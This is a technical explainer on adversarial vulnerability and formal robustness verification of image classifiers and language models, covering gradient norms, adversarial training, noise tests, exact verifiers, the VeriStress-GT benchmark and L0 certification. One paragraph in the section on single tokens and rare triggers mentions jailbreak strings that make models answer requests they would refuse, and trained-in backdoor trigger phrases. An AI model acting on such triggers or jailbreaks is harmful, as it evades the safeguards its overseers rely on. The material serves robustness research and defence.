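To see what happens after training, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues took CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes, and enlarged the images to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying pixels. They trained networks of nearly the same structure and size at each resolution. The average L1 norm over test images still grew in proportion to √d.

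The sum of the influences need not grow when pixels are copied, because copying adds no information. If a network first averaged each block of copies back into one pixel, doubling the number of pixels per side would cut each slope to a quarter and leave the sum unchanged. In the trained networks, each slope fell only to about half, so the sum roughly doubled.

Adversarial training, which means training on attacked images with or without clean ones, weakened the growth. With strong enough PGD attacks during training, the growth disappeared, but accuracy on clean images began to fall at around the same point. On originally high-resolution photographs, adversarial training gave a better trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability than shrinking the images did, so the fine detail was useful. The slopes were also much larger on test images than on training images, and the gap grew like √d, so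 influences estimated from the training data alone will be too low.

Part of a model's vulnerability to attack comes from fine patterns that change sign from pixel to pixel. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) examines a vision transformer that detects images unlike its training data. The network enlarges CIFAR images from 32 to 224 or 384 pixels per side before processing them. An attacker who could change only the small image had a harder time fooling the same network than one who could change the enlarged copy. Any change to the small image spreads smoothly over a block of the large one, so positive and negative slopes within the block partly cancel.

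### Newer networks and real photographs

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, tested newer networks, including some with residual connections. They shrank high-resolution photographs to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side and trained separate models at each size. Across three image collections, four architectures and four training or defence methods, they trained 192 networks. They used PGD to look for the smallest change that fooled each network, and recorded the mean squared change needed to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly.

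The table shows some of their results for photographs of vegetable seeds, converted to a typical change per colour value on the 0 to 255 scale. CLIP is an image encoder trained on captioned pictures from the web. Here, a small classifier uses its output.

| Network and defence | 64 pixels per side | 400 pixels per side | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP, no defence | 0.34 | 0.11 | 3.2 times |
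| CLIP, adversarial training | 0.54 | 0.23 | 2.4 times |
| EfficientNetV2, JPEG compression | 1.38 | 0.66 | 2.1 times |
| ResNet-50, denoising | 2.15 | 1.07 | 2.0 times |

Larger images needed smaller changes per pixel, as the √d result predicts. Between 64 and 400 pixels per side, √d grows by a factor of 6.25, so the required change would have fallen by that factor if the margin and the L2 norm of its gradient had stayed the same. It fell by only a factor of two to three. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues didn't measure slopes, so it's unclear how much of the difference comes from the margins. The CLIP model also resizes every image to 224 pixels per side, so its encoder always receives the same number of inputs. PGD may miss smaller attacks, so these figures are upper limits on the changes needed.

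Some researchers attribute adversarial examples to high dimension itself. Shafahi and co-authors proved that if each class of images is spread over the unit cube with a bounded density, then for any classifier, almost every image has an adversarial example nearby once the dimension is high enough. If this theorem applied to photographs, it would be pointless to look for a robust image classifier, with or without concentrated influence.

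Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues checked the assumption by fitting a box around each class, aligned with the directions in which its images vary most. The volume of the box was e^(−λn) for n features, and for the seed photographs the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 pixels per side to 2.91 at 96. These values are rough estimates, because they had to generate at least 30,000 altered copies per class to calculate them. At 96 pixels, a class fits in a box of volume about e^(−80,000), and its density is so high that the theorem's probability bound is below zero. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a robust classifier for such images. It is still unknown whether the vulnerability comes from the geometry of the data or from the networks.

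### What adversarial training does to the slopes

Adversarial training makes influences smaller. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) compares publicly available networks on 10,000 images from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. The networks include two sizes of Swin, a type of vision transformer. The attacks could change each colour value by up to 4 on a scale of 0 to 255.

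| Network | Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Average L1 norm of the loss gradient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | standard | 76% | 0% | 3,013 |
| ResNet-50 | adversarial | 64% | 35% | 57 |
| Swin-B | standard | 85% | 0% | 3,892 |
| Swin-B | adversarial | 77% | 56% | 37 |
| Swin-L | standard | 86% | 0% | 2,408 |
| Swin-L | adversarial | 79% | 60% | 34 |

The sums fell by a factor of 50 to 100, but they are averages of slopes at unaltered images, and the accuracies under attack show only that particular attacks failed. The same data show that small slopes can be misleading evidence of robustness. For the standard ResNet-50, a ten-step PGD attack failed on 0.25% of the images, about 25, and the average L1 norm on those was 0.03. AutoAttack, a stronger collection of attacks, fooled the network on every image, including those 25.

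It is much less clear whether adversarial training also concentrates the influence. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues report that an adversarially trained Swin has sparser gradients than one trained with a direct penalty on the L1 norm, but both models are robust, so the comparison doesn't show how robust models differ from standard ones. The adversarially trained model's additional near-zero slopes are mostly in the green channel and lie between 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻⁹. Slopes that small would hardly affect a tail loss, since even if all 150,000 features of an image had a slope of 10⁻⁹, the total would be 0.00015.

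More direct evidence from Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggests instead that adversarial training does not concentrate the slopes. If it did, the effective number of features would fall, and the L1 norm would fall faster than the L2 norm. Across their CIFAR-10 networks, the two average norms were almost exactly proportional, with the same ratio for every training method they tried. Adversarial training seems to have shrunk all the slopes together, leaving the effective number of features about the same. These were small convolutional networks, and large vision transformers might behave differently.

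Adversarial training does change where the large slopes are. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues correlated slope size with edge strength in each image, both on a logarithmic scale. The correlation was −0.45 for a standard Swin and +0.56 for an adversarially trained one, so the standard network was most sensitive in flat areas such as sky, and the robust one along outlines. When they trained a network to align its slopes with edges, without penalising the size of the slopes, its accuracy under attack rose from 0% to 35%. Edges take up a small part of many images, which may help in proving robustness near a single image. But their positions vary between images, so no fixed set of pixels could serve as the retained features.

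### Confident answers from 5% of the pixels

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) reported a well-known result that seems to contradict all this. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, they found that CIFAR-10 networks stay at least 99% confident when they see less than 5% of an image's pixels, on average, or about 50 pixels out of 1,024.

To find these pixels, they start with the full image, then repeatedly find the pixel that matters least to the network's confidence and replace it with the average colour. On ImageNet they used a faster variant that ranks pixels by gradient, and the Inception v3 network needed about 9% of the pixels for 90% confidence. Four participants who saw only the 5% of pixels that remained in CIFAR-10 images classified 19% of the images correctly, while ResNet18, an 18-layer residual network, got 95% right, almost the same as on full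 images.

Carter and colleagues also tested whether the networks were merely overconfident on strange inputs. They trained new networks on only these pixels, and the new networks reached nearly the usual accuracy on test images reduced in the same way, so the pixels carry real information about the class. A network trained on full images did no better than guessing on random 5% subsets of the pixels, and networks trained on such subsets reached only about 50% accuracy.

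A small set of pixels can be sufficient for a classification even when every pixel has equal influence. Suppose a linear margin gives each of 1,024 pixels a weight of 0.01, with grey at 0. In one image, 538 pixels are at 0.5 and support the class, while 486 are at −0.5 and oppose it. The 52 extra supporting pixels give a margin of 52 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.26. If we keep any 52 of the supporting pixels and turn the rest of the image grey, the margin is still 0.26. Only 5% of the pixels are then needed, although the effective number of features is 1,024. Lowering every pixel of the original image by 0.03 changes the answer.

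Keeping all 538 supporting pixels would raise the margin to 2.69. Removing the least helpful pixels first discards the evidence against the class, which may be why the real networks were slightly more confident on the reduced images than on the full ones.

Many different sets of 52 pixels work in the toy model, and real networks also have several working sets. A second search method found sets in other parts of the CIFAR-10 images. The sets also depend on the network. One ResNet18 classified 95% of its own reduced images correctly, but a second ResNet18, trained from a different random start, classified only 26% of the same images correctly. Carter and colleagues also found small, meaningless sets in an adversarially trained network.

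The search tries only one value for the hidden pixels, but a certificate requires the answer to hold for every permitted value, as it does in De Palma and colleagues' verified explanations.

### Why surviving random noise is weak evidence

Another test is to add random noise to an image many times and see whether the model's answer changes. Sutton, Tyukin and colleagues (2024) did this for networks that separate two classes of images in *Can we certify adversarial robustness for classifiers learning high dimensional data?* For each image, they found the smallest adversarial change they could, then drew 2,000 random changes from a ball with a radius several times the size of that change.

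| | CIFAR-10 | Fashion MNIST (clothing) | GTSRB (traffic signs) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test images with an adversarial example | 90% | 53% | 77% |
| Of these, misclassified after any of 2,000 random changes, ball 2 times as large | 0.17% | 0.09% | 0.36% |
| The same, ball 5 times as large | 2.6% | 13% | 5.1% |

(Each figure is the median over all the pairs of classes.)

Most of the vulnerable images passed 2,000 noise tests, even with a ball five times as large as the smallest attack. Sutton and colleagues call this a paradox of apparent stability. It happens because random changes to different pixels mostly cancel, while an attacker chooses changes that all push the model's output in the same direction.

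For a linear margin with slopes gᵢ, we can calculate the gap. An L∞ attack of radius r lowers the margin by r × Σ|gᵢ|. Noise that changes each feature by a random amount between −r and r shifts the margin by about r × √(Σgᵢ²/3), which is the standard deviation of the shift. The ratio of the two is

√(3 × effective number of features).

With an effective number of 1,960, as for random slopes on CIFAR-10, the attack is 77 times as strong as typical noise. The largest of 2,000 random shifts is usually about 3.4 standard deviations, or 4% of the attack's shift, so the noise would have to be more than 20 times as large as the attack for one of them to cause a misclassification. Real networks do somewhat worse than this under noise. At five times the attack's size, 2.6% of the CIFAR-10 images already failed, so the networks' margins can't be linear over such distances.

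When the effective number is 2.5, the ratio is only 2.7, and 2,000 random samples would come close to the worst case. So a network that withstands noise but fails under a tiny attack probably depends on many features. Noise tests are therefore most misleading for models that lack the structure this kind of certificate needs.

A model may still depend on many features even if random noise lowers its margin by a large fraction of what an attack does. Suppose the margin is c − ReLU(δ₁) − … − ReLU(δₙ), where δᵢ is the change to feature i. An attacker who raises every feature by r lowers the margin by nr. Noise that moves each feature up or down by r with equal probability lowers it by nr/2 on average, because downward moves leave the margin unchanged. The noise therefore does half as much damage as the attack for any n, although all the features have equal influence.

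### Language models: formats and typos

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A token has no natural unit of change. An attacker replaces it with another from a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000, so the perturbation sets are L0 sets. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, trying every replacement of a single token takes 100 million runs, which would give an exact proof for a one-token answer. Trying every pair of replacements takes about 5 × 10¹⁵ runs.

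Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026) measured how sensitive language models are to changes that shouldn't matter to a human reader, in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*. They used classification tasks in which the first generated token gives the answer. Some changes altered the format of the prompt template, and others altered the text with typing errors, invisible characters, look-alike letters and markup. For each task, they took 200 examples and made 200 random variants of each. The table shows how much of their original accuracy the models lost on average.

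| Model | Format changes | Text changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26% | 21% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 17% | 27% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 18% | 3% |

The effect on accuracy varied widely between tasks, from a slight gain to a loss of 62%. The averages overstate the sensitivity on a typical task, because Zhou and colleagues kept only tasks on which the changes lowered accuracy by more than 1%. In separate tests where Qwen wrote short answers, text changes lowered its score by 34 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and by 36 points on the TriviaQA quiz questions.

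These results measure average influence over random variants. A format change can alter many tokens at once, so we can't infer from them how much influence any single token can have. The models are also small, with public weights, and the percentages may not carry over to frontier models, which are much larger and get far more training after pretraining.

Zhou and colleagues trace much of the loss to a systematic shift. In these models, random changes often push an internal value in the same direction, as in the ReLU example above, so their effects don't cancel on average. Subtracting an estimate of the shift recovered more than half of the lost accuracy in most of the model averages, usually with somewhat worse results on clean prompts. Zhou and colleagues also prove that certain examples will keep their correct answer on at least 90% of random variants. The better of their two methods certified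 8 to 32% of examples before the correction and 14 to 64% after it, depending on the model and the kind of change. Because the guarantees are about random variants, an attacker could still choose one of the up to 10% that may fail.

### Few directions inside a language model

The damage from random changes was surprising because Sutton and colleagues had found that image networks were stable under noise. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to dimension. The earlier theory assumes that data vary in very many directions, so random effects cancel. In the language models, the internal representations for each task spanned only four or five principal components, the directions along which a set of points varies most.

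These directions don't give a certificate the structure it needs, because they are not input features and each one can depend on every token in the prompt. Principal components also describe only the prompts someone collected. An attacker may find a prompt that moves the representation in a direction where ordinary prompts hardly vary, and the model's answer may be very sensitive to that change.

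Having few directions may even make a model more vulnerable. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) studies networks that represent more concepts than they have dimensions, so the concepts' directions cannot all be perpendicular. Suppose a network stores three concepts as arrows 120 degrees apart in a plane. Moving the representation by 1 along the first arrow lowers the reading for each of the other two by 0.5, so an attacker can suppress one concept by adding evidence for another.

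One experiment used a vision transformer with 384 internal dimensions, trained on CIFAR-10. Stronger weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, reduced the number of dimensions the model effectively used. As that number fell, the pattern of successful attacks matched the predicted overlaps more closely. This is a correlation in one network, but it is a reason not to count low dimension as robustness.

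### Single tokens and rare triggers

The design of transformers makes some kinds of sensitivity easier to learn than others. In an attention layer, each position takes a weighted average over the tokens, and a token with score s gets a weight proportional to eˢ. If all the scores lie between −1 and 1, no token in a prompt of 1,000 can get more than e²/1,000 of the weight, or about 0.7%. For one token to get half of the weight when the others have equal scores, its score has to be about 6.9 higher than theirs.

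A transformer needs only one high attention score to compute a function that depends on one recognisable token, such as "not". Parity, which is 1 if an odd number of the input bits are 1, is much harder. Flipping any bit of any input changes the answer, so all the tokens in a 1,000-token input matter equally. Averaging gives each token a share of 1/1,000, so flipping one bit makes only a small difference, which later layers have to magnify. They also magnify any error in the weights, so a small training error can ruin the result. Transformers do have trouble learning parity on long inputs.

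This favours functions with low average sensitivity, but it doesn't limit the worst case. The AND of 30 bits has extremely low average sensitivity, and an attention layer can compute it by giving a high score to any 0. Adversarial prompts exploit the same gap between average and worst case. People have found short strings that make a model answer requests it would otherwise refuse, although random text of the same length almost never does. Whoever trains a model can also teach it to behave differently when a particular phrase appears. Tests on ordinary prompts will then show almost no influence for the tokens in that phrase, even without the cryptography behind undetectable backdoors.

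Most frontier models are available only through queries, so outsiders can show that a token matters but have no practical way to prove that it doesn't.

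## Verifying the network exactly over the features that remain

After bounding the tail, you still need m, the smallest margin an attacker can reach by moving only the retained features. If you hold the tail features at their original values, they add a constant to each first-layer neuron. You can fold these constants into the biases, which leaves a network with k inputs. If an exact verifier proves that this smaller network's margin never falls below 0.3, and the tail loss τ is 0.1, then the original network's margin is at least 0.2 over the whole perturbation set.

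You subtract τ from the margin, then use the verifier to prove that the result stays positive. It's better to do this separately for each rival class, because the tail can affect them differently. Suppose the verified margin is 0.30 over class A and 0.08 over class B, with tail losses of 0.10 and 0.02. Both differences are positive, but subtracting 0.10 from both margins would make the proof fail for B.

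If the verifier instead finds a point where the margin is at most τ, the next step is to evaluate the original network there. If the original network's margin is zero or less, the point is a genuine counterexample; otherwise, the question remains open.

Holding the tail fixed also reduces the number of unstable neurons, which are those that can be either on or off within the perturbation set. With an L∞ radius of 0.1, the input to a first-layer neuron with 784 weights of size 0.05 can move by up to 3.9 if every pixel varies, but only by 0.05 if ten pixels do. With ten pixels, the neuron can switch only if its input starts within 0.05 of zero.

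### Splitting on neurons

A mixed-integer program is an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. It can represent a ReLU network exactly. For an unstable neuron with input s between l and u, add a variable a that is 0 or 1, and require the output z to satisfy

z ≥ 0, z ≥ s, z ≤ u·a, z ≤ s − l(1 − a).

Setting a = 1 forces z = s, and setting a = 0 forces z = 0. Stable neurons need no such variable. The limits l and u can come from interval arithmetic. Loose limits slow the solver down, but the encoding remains exact.

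The solver searches for the smallest margin by branching on the values of the a's. At each node, it lets the undecided a's take fractional values, which gives a linear program whose optimum is a lower bound on the margin. It can drop a branch once this bound exceeds the smallest margin found so far. This method gives you m itself, along with the input that attains it. You can instead minimise the radius at which some rival class's score reaches that of the predicted class. Troxell and colleagues use this version to compute a network's exact robustness radius at an input.

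Specialised verifiers use the same kind of tree but bound each node with methods that are faster than a general solver. α,β-CROWN, for example, runs linear bound propagation at every node. If the bound is too loose, it splits the problem into two smaller ones, one with an unstable neuron on and one with it off. NeuralSAT treats the on/off choices as true/false variables in a logic problem. When it finds an impossible combination of choices, it records a rule that excludes that combination from the rest of the search.

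If u neurons are unstable, all these methods may have to examine 2ᵘ combinations. They work best when few neurons are unstable, even if dozens of features remain.

### Splitting the input box

When only a handful of features remain, you can cut their ranges into pieces instead. Take the margin

M(x₁, x₂) = 0.5 + ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁),

with x₁ between −1 and 1, x₂ between −0.2 and 0.2, and a tail loss of 0.1. We need to prove that M stays above 0.1.

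Over the whole box, both neurons are unstable. Linear bound propagation replaces ReLU(x₁) with its upper line, (x₁ + 1)/2, and ReLU(x₁ + x₂) with a lower line, α(x₁ + x₂). The best choice, α = 1/2, cancels the x₁ terms and gives M ≥ x₂/2 ≥ −0.1. This bound is too weak to certify robustness, so we split the range of x₁ in half.

| Range of x₁ | Lower bound on M | After subtracting the tail loss | Next step |
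| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| [−1, 1] | −0.1 | −0.2 | split at 0 |
| [−1, 0] | 0.5 | 0.4 | done |
| [0, 1] | 0.3 | 0.2 | done |

In the left half, the subtracted neuron outputs 0 and the other one can't be negative, so M ≥ 0.5. In the right half, the subtracted neuron equals x₁, and choosing α = 1 for the other neuron gives M ≥ 0.5 + x₂, which is at least 0.3. With the tail included, the margin is therefore at least 0.2 everywhere.

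Interval arithmetic needs many more pieces. For x₁ above 0.2, its bound is 0.3 minus the width of the piece, so the pieces have to be narrower than 0.2. Repeated halving then examines 15 boxes instead of 3.

Which feature you cut also matters. Cutting only x₂, however finely, would never raise the linear bound above −0.1 on the slice that contains x₂ = −0.2. A simple rule is to cut the feature with the largest product of influence bound and remaining width. Both influence bounds are 1 here, so the products are 2 for x₁ and 0.4 for x₂, and the rule picks x₁.

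Subtracting a single τ for the whole box can waste a lot of the margin. Suppose x₁ lies in [0, 1], a tail feature t lies in [0, 0.3] with original value 0, and

M = 0.2 + x₁ − 2·ReLU(x₁ + t − 1).

With t = 0, the smallest margin is 0.2. The slope along t can be −2, so the tail loss is 0.6 and the proof fails. But t only matters when x₁ is above 0.7, where the margin is large. If you split x₁ at 0.7 and bound the tail separately in each piece, the left piece has a margin of at least 0.2 and no tail loss. The right piece has a margin of at least 0.9 and a tail loss of 0.6, which leaves 0.3. This certifies the answer with two pieces, without retaining t.

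The number of pieces doesn't depend directly on the number of neurons, so input splitting suits networks such as those for ACAS Xu, which have five inputs and 300 neurons.

### Checking only the corners

If the margin is concave, its minimum over a box is at one of the corners, as it was for one class of the input-convex networks above. Every point in the box is a weighted average of the corners, and a concave function's value there is at least the same weighted average of its values at the corners. Evaluating all 2ᵏ corners therefore gives m exactly, without any splitting.

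In a network with one hidden layer, the margin over a given rival is a weighted sum of ReLUs plus a constant, and it is concave if every weight is zero or negative. The margin 1 − 3·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) from the earlier example has this form. At the four corners of the unit square it is 1, 1, 1 and −2, so its minimum over the square is −2. If the margin over each rival is concave, so is the overall margin, because the minimum of concave functions is concave.

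Only the unstable neurons need weights of the right sign, because the others are linear over the box. The first two-neuron example, M(t) = c + ReLU(t + 1) − ReLU(t) on [−1, 1], has one positive weight, but that neuron never switches off. The margin is therefore concave on this interval, and evaluating it at the two ends, where it equals c and c + 1, gives the exact minimum, which PGD and neuron-by-neuron bounds both missed. Fixing the tail features makes more neurons stable, so a margin that wasn't concave before can become concave.

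| Method | Number of steps in the worst case | Where it works best |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checking corners | 2ᵏ evaluations | concave margin, up to about 20 retained features |
| Splitting the box | exponential in k | up to five or ten retained features, many unstable neurons |
| Splitting on neurons | 2ᵘ bounds | more retained features, few unstable neurons |
| Mixed-integer program | 2ᵘ linear programs | small networks, when you need the exact minimum or radius |

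(The feature counts are rough guides, and a verifier can combine the methods, for example by cutting the box a few times and then splitting the remaining unstable neurons.)

### Tighter bounds on each piece

A tighter bound at each node means fewer splits. The usual linear relaxation bounds each neuron separately, so it doesn't capture how the neurons' values depend on each other. A semidefinite relaxation is much tighter. It adds a variable for the product of every pair of values, whether inputs or neurons, and requires the matrix of these products to be positive semidefinite. For 784 inputs and 500 neurons, the matrix has about 826,000 distinct entries, and the relaxation is very slow to solve.

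Maleki, Sadig and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations*, include only selected products. If x and z both lie between 0 and 1, for example, they bound the variable η that stands for x·z by four linear inequalities:

η ≥ 0, η ≥ x + z − 1, η ≤ x, η ≤ z.

At x = z = 0.9, this puts η between 0.8 and 0.9, while the true product is 0.81. The method then adds variables ξ and ζ for x² and z², and requires η² ≤ ξζ. This is a second-order cone constraint, which solvers handle much faster than a condition on the whole table.

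The squares can also be expressed using the network's weights. The output z of a ReLU is either 0 or equal to its input s, so z² = z·s. Since s is a weighted sum of the neuron's inputs, z² is a weighted sum of the products of z with those inputs. The method represents selected products individually and encloses the rest in a single interval, much as a certificate treats retained features and the tail. It chooses the products by ranking unstable neurons by their influence on the margin times the width of their input range.

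The resulting bound is at least as tight as the one from the linear relaxation with the same limits on the neurons. Adding more products can only tighten it, up to the bound from the full semidefinite relaxation. Maleki and colleagues report that the method certifies more images than the linear relaxation on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and is competitive with α,β-CROWN. On a fully connected MNIST network, it was orders of magnitude faster than the semidefinite relaxation.

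Treating each rival class separately also saves time. If a fast verifier rules out eight of the nine rivals, only the ninth goes to a slower one. On the fully connected MNIST network, this approach certified as many images as the semidefinite relaxation alone and cut the average time by up to 86%.

With few retained features, even the full semidefinite relaxation may be practical. Ten inputs and 50 unstable neurons give fewer than 1,900 products.

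### Test problems with known answers

The reliability of exact verifiers is hard to judge because, for most realistic problems, the only way to learn the right answer is to run a verifier. Troxell and colleagues therefore wrote VeriStress-GT, a program that builds networks whose robustness follows from how it builds them. They used it to generate 225 robust problems in nine families.

- **Exact radius.** A mixed-integer program computes the smallest L∞ change that flips the answer, and the perturbation set gets a slightly smaller radius, up to 99.99% of it.
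- **Exclusive pairs.** Neurons come in pairs that can't both be off.
- **Corners.** The margin is concave, and the program sets its constant term so that the margin is positive at every corner.
- **Constant on the box.** The first layers map the whole perturbation set to a single point, so the layers after them have no effect on robustness, however large they are.
- **Paired biases.** A convolutional network adds up differences ReLU(s + b) − ReLU(s + c) with b > c, which are never negative.
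- **Contraction.** Each layer of a convolutional network shrinks any change by a fixed factor. Ten layers with a factor of 0.9 leave 35% of it.
- **Attention (two families).** In one, the highest-scoring token at each position can't change. In the other, one token always gets most of the attention weight. Both limit how far the output can move.
- **Polynomials.** The activation function is a power instead of a ReLU, and the input lies just far enough from a known point on the decision boundary.

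The exclusive pairs show why such problems can be difficult. Suppose two neurons have inputs 0.1 + t and 0.1 − t, with t between −0.5 and 0.5. Each input ranges from −0.4 to 0.6, so either neuron could be off. But the inputs always add up to 0.2, so the larger output is at least 0.1. A relaxation that treats the neurons separately also allows both outputs to be 0, and in a network with 128 such pairs, it can make this error in every pair.

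The answers to the 22 polynomial problems are less certain than the others. The program searches numerically from 50 random starting points for any other part of the decision boundary that enters the box, and the search could miss one.

The table shows how many problems each of five leading verifiers solved. Each had 600 seconds per problem on a 32-core server without GPUs, which probably put α,β-CROWN at a disadvantage because it computes bounds much faster on a GPU. The last two rows are existing benchmarks from the verification competition VNN-COMP, with a limit of 360 seconds.

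| Problems | Total | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | Marabou | nnenum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact radius | 31 | 19 | 27 | 19 | 19 | 24 |
| Exclusive pairs | 14 | 13 | 6 | 14 | 2 | 0 |
| Corners | 22 | 19 | 19 | 19 | 12 | 0 |
| Constant on the box | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Paired biases | 46 | 36 | 35 | 36 | 34 | 31 |
| Contraction | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Attention, fixed order | 17 | 17 | 17 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
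| Attention, dominant token | 18 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Polynomials | 22 | 16 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| VNN-COMP, fully connected MNIST | 90 | 41 | 35 | 47 | 38 | 37 |
| VNN-COMP, oval21 (convolutional) | 30 | 15 | 18 | 8 | 20 | 3 |

Of the 225 problems, α,β-CROWN solved 193, NeuralSAT 188, PyRAT 160, Marabou 122 and nnenum 102. (The nnenum rows add up to 105, but the paper's overall count is 102.) These totals depend heavily on which network types each verifier supports. Marabou couldn't process any of the 57 attention and polynomial problems, yet it solved the most on oval21. NeuralSAT did best close to the exact radius, and PyRAT did best on the exclusive pairs, where it took 21 seconds on average. If one verifier fails to find a proof, it is therefore worth trying another.

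No verifier solved all 22 corner problems, although they were constructed so that evaluating the corners is enough to solve them. A general-purpose verifier bounds the neurons and does not use the fact that the margin is concave.

### What makes a problem difficult

Troxell and colleagues also describe each problem by five numbers, which they call its difficulty profile:

- the smallest margin at a sample of points in the perturbation set;
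- the gap between that margin and the lower bound from interval arithmetic, divided by the size of the margin;
- the fraction of neurons that are unstable;
- the logarithm of the number of clearly different gradients at the sampled points, as a rough count of linear regions;
- the effective gradient dimension.

The last of these is the average over the sampled points x of

‖∇M(x)‖₁² / (‖∇M(x)‖₂² + η),

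where ‖∇M(x)‖₁ is the sum of the absolute slopes, ‖∇M(x)‖₂ is the root of the sum of their squares, and η is a small constant that prevents division by zero. This is the effective number of features with slopes at individual points in place of influence bounds.

The effective number of features and the effective gradient dimension can differ greatly. In the earlier example of −max(t₁, …, t₁₀₀), the effective number of features is 100, but the effective gradient dimension is 1, because at almost every point only one feature has a nonzero slope. A low effective gradient dimension therefore doesn't prove that few features matter.

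When the effective gradient dimension was small, the fraction of unstable neurons had little effect on how often verifiers timed out across the benchmarks. This is some of the most direct evidence that existing verifiers do better when few features are influential, even though they don't look for such features. Similarly, seven oval21 problems that at most two verifiers could solve had dimensions above 1,000, more than twice the highest value among the MNIST problems.

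A low dimension doesn't guarantee a fast proof. The corner problems had dimensions near 0, which is possible only if the slopes at most sampled points are zero or negligible, but verifiers still slowed down or timed out as the interval bounds got looser. Loose bounds were probably also the main obstacle in the last 16 MNIST problems, where the relative gap was at least 200,000. The evidence is correlational, and most of the 225 networks are artificial, so these patterns may not hold for trained networks in general.

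### False answers and a bug

All 225 problems are meant to be robust, but Marabou reported a counterexample for five of them, NeuralSAT for two and nnenum for one. Many of these errors come from numerical tolerances. At 99.9% of the exact radius, for instance, a point just outside the perturbation set may be a real counterexample, and a verifier that allows small rounding errors can accept it. The solver that computes the radius also has tolerances, so the correct answers to the problems closest to the exact radius are somewhat uncertain too.

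You can catch this kind of error by checking the reported point. A false "robust" verdict is more dangerous, and Troxell and colleagues found a bug that produced such verdicts. The bug showed up when they set the radius slightly above the exact one, where a counterexample had to exist.

To prove that an image of a 7 is robust, a verifier has to rule out all nine other digits. The faulty verifier had an optional first step that checked these digits one at a time with a mixed-integer program and returned only the last result. If some change could make the network classify the 7 as a 1 but none could make it classify the 7 as a 9, and 9 came last, the verifier reported "robust". The developers have since corrected it to report "robust" only after ruling out every other digit.

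Such a bug could go unnoticed in VNN-COMP. In the 2025 competition, a problem counted as robust if no tool found a valid counterexample, and a majority vote settled some disagreements caused by numerical tolerances. If every tool misses a counterexample, a false "robust" result counts as correct. When a certificate matters, it's sensible to test the verifier on similar networks with known counterexamples and to require a margin well above the tail loss.

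### When the attacker may change any few features

Under an L0 attack, the verifier doesn't know which features will change. There are

784 × 783 × 782 × 781 × 780 / 120 ≈ 2.4 × 10¹²

ways to choose 5 of the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. Each choice gives a box in which those five pixels take any value and the others stay fixed. Checking a million boxes per second would take 28 days per image, and allowing a sixth pixel would extend this to ten years.

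Influence bounds can reduce the number of choices to check. With 20 features retained, an attacker who changes five features can lower the margin through the tail by at most the sum of the five largest tail influences, each multiplied by its permitted change. The answer is certified if the smallest margin over the 15,504 ways to choose five retained features exceeds this tail loss. As with the 3-junta, though, a model that concentrates its influence may well have no L0 certificate.

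Verifying a network without such a small set of features requires checking many choices of features to perturb at once. Linear bound propagation can do this because its last step, minimising a linear function over the perturbation set, is easy for an L0 attack on t features. The most the attack can lower the function is the sum of the t largest drops that individual features can cause.

*Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) gives an example with three features between −1 and 1, an input of (−0.3, 0, 0.65) and the function 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 7x₃. The function's value at the input is 3.95, and changing x₁, x₂ or x₃ alone can lower it by at most 1.4, 3 or 11.55, respectively. If the attacker can change two features, the minimum is 3.95 − 3 − 11.55 = −10.6. Treating the set of possible attacks as a box, which lets all three features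 change at once, would give −12.

They prove that this "top-t" bound is the exact minimum of the linear function and describe the convex hull of the L0 set, the smallest convex set that contains it. The hull consists of the points in the box whose fractional movements, summed over all features, are at most t. A feature's fractional movement is the distance it has moved divided by the distance from its original value to the end of its range in that direction. For example, a feature that moves from 0.7 to 0.3 in the range [−1, 1] has a fractional movement of 0.4/1.7, or about 0.24. A linear function has the same minimum over a set as over its convex hull, so replacing the L0 set with its hull does not loosen the bound at this step.

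Without the box, the set is simpler and has almost the same volume when there are many features. But a single feature could then move t times as far as its range allows, which lowers the bound in the example to 3.95 − 2 × 11.55 = −19.15.

The top-t bound alone is rarely enough to certify robustness, because the neuron relaxations have to hold for every choice of pixels. For attacks on a single pixel, it certified 94 of the 97 robust images on a fully connected MNIST network, but between 0 and 57 of about 94 on four convolutional ones. On Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, it certified none of 219 images.

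### Covering designs

A verifier can divide the problem with a covering design. This is a collection of blocks, each containing more than t features, such that every set of t features lies inside at least one block. For example, the blocks {1, 3, 7}, {1, 3, 8} and {3, 7, 8} contain every pair from {1, 3, 7, 8}, so three proofs replace six. If the verifier can't prove robustness for a block, it covers that block with smaller ones.

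Using larger blocks greatly reduces the number needed to cover every set of five pixels. A block of 50 pixels contains 2.1 million such sets, so at least 1.15 million blocks are needed. A block of 200 pixels contains 2.5 billion, which lowers the minimum to 962, although real designs need more because the blocks overlap. But the more pixels a block has, the harder it is to prove that none of its sets of five can change the answer.

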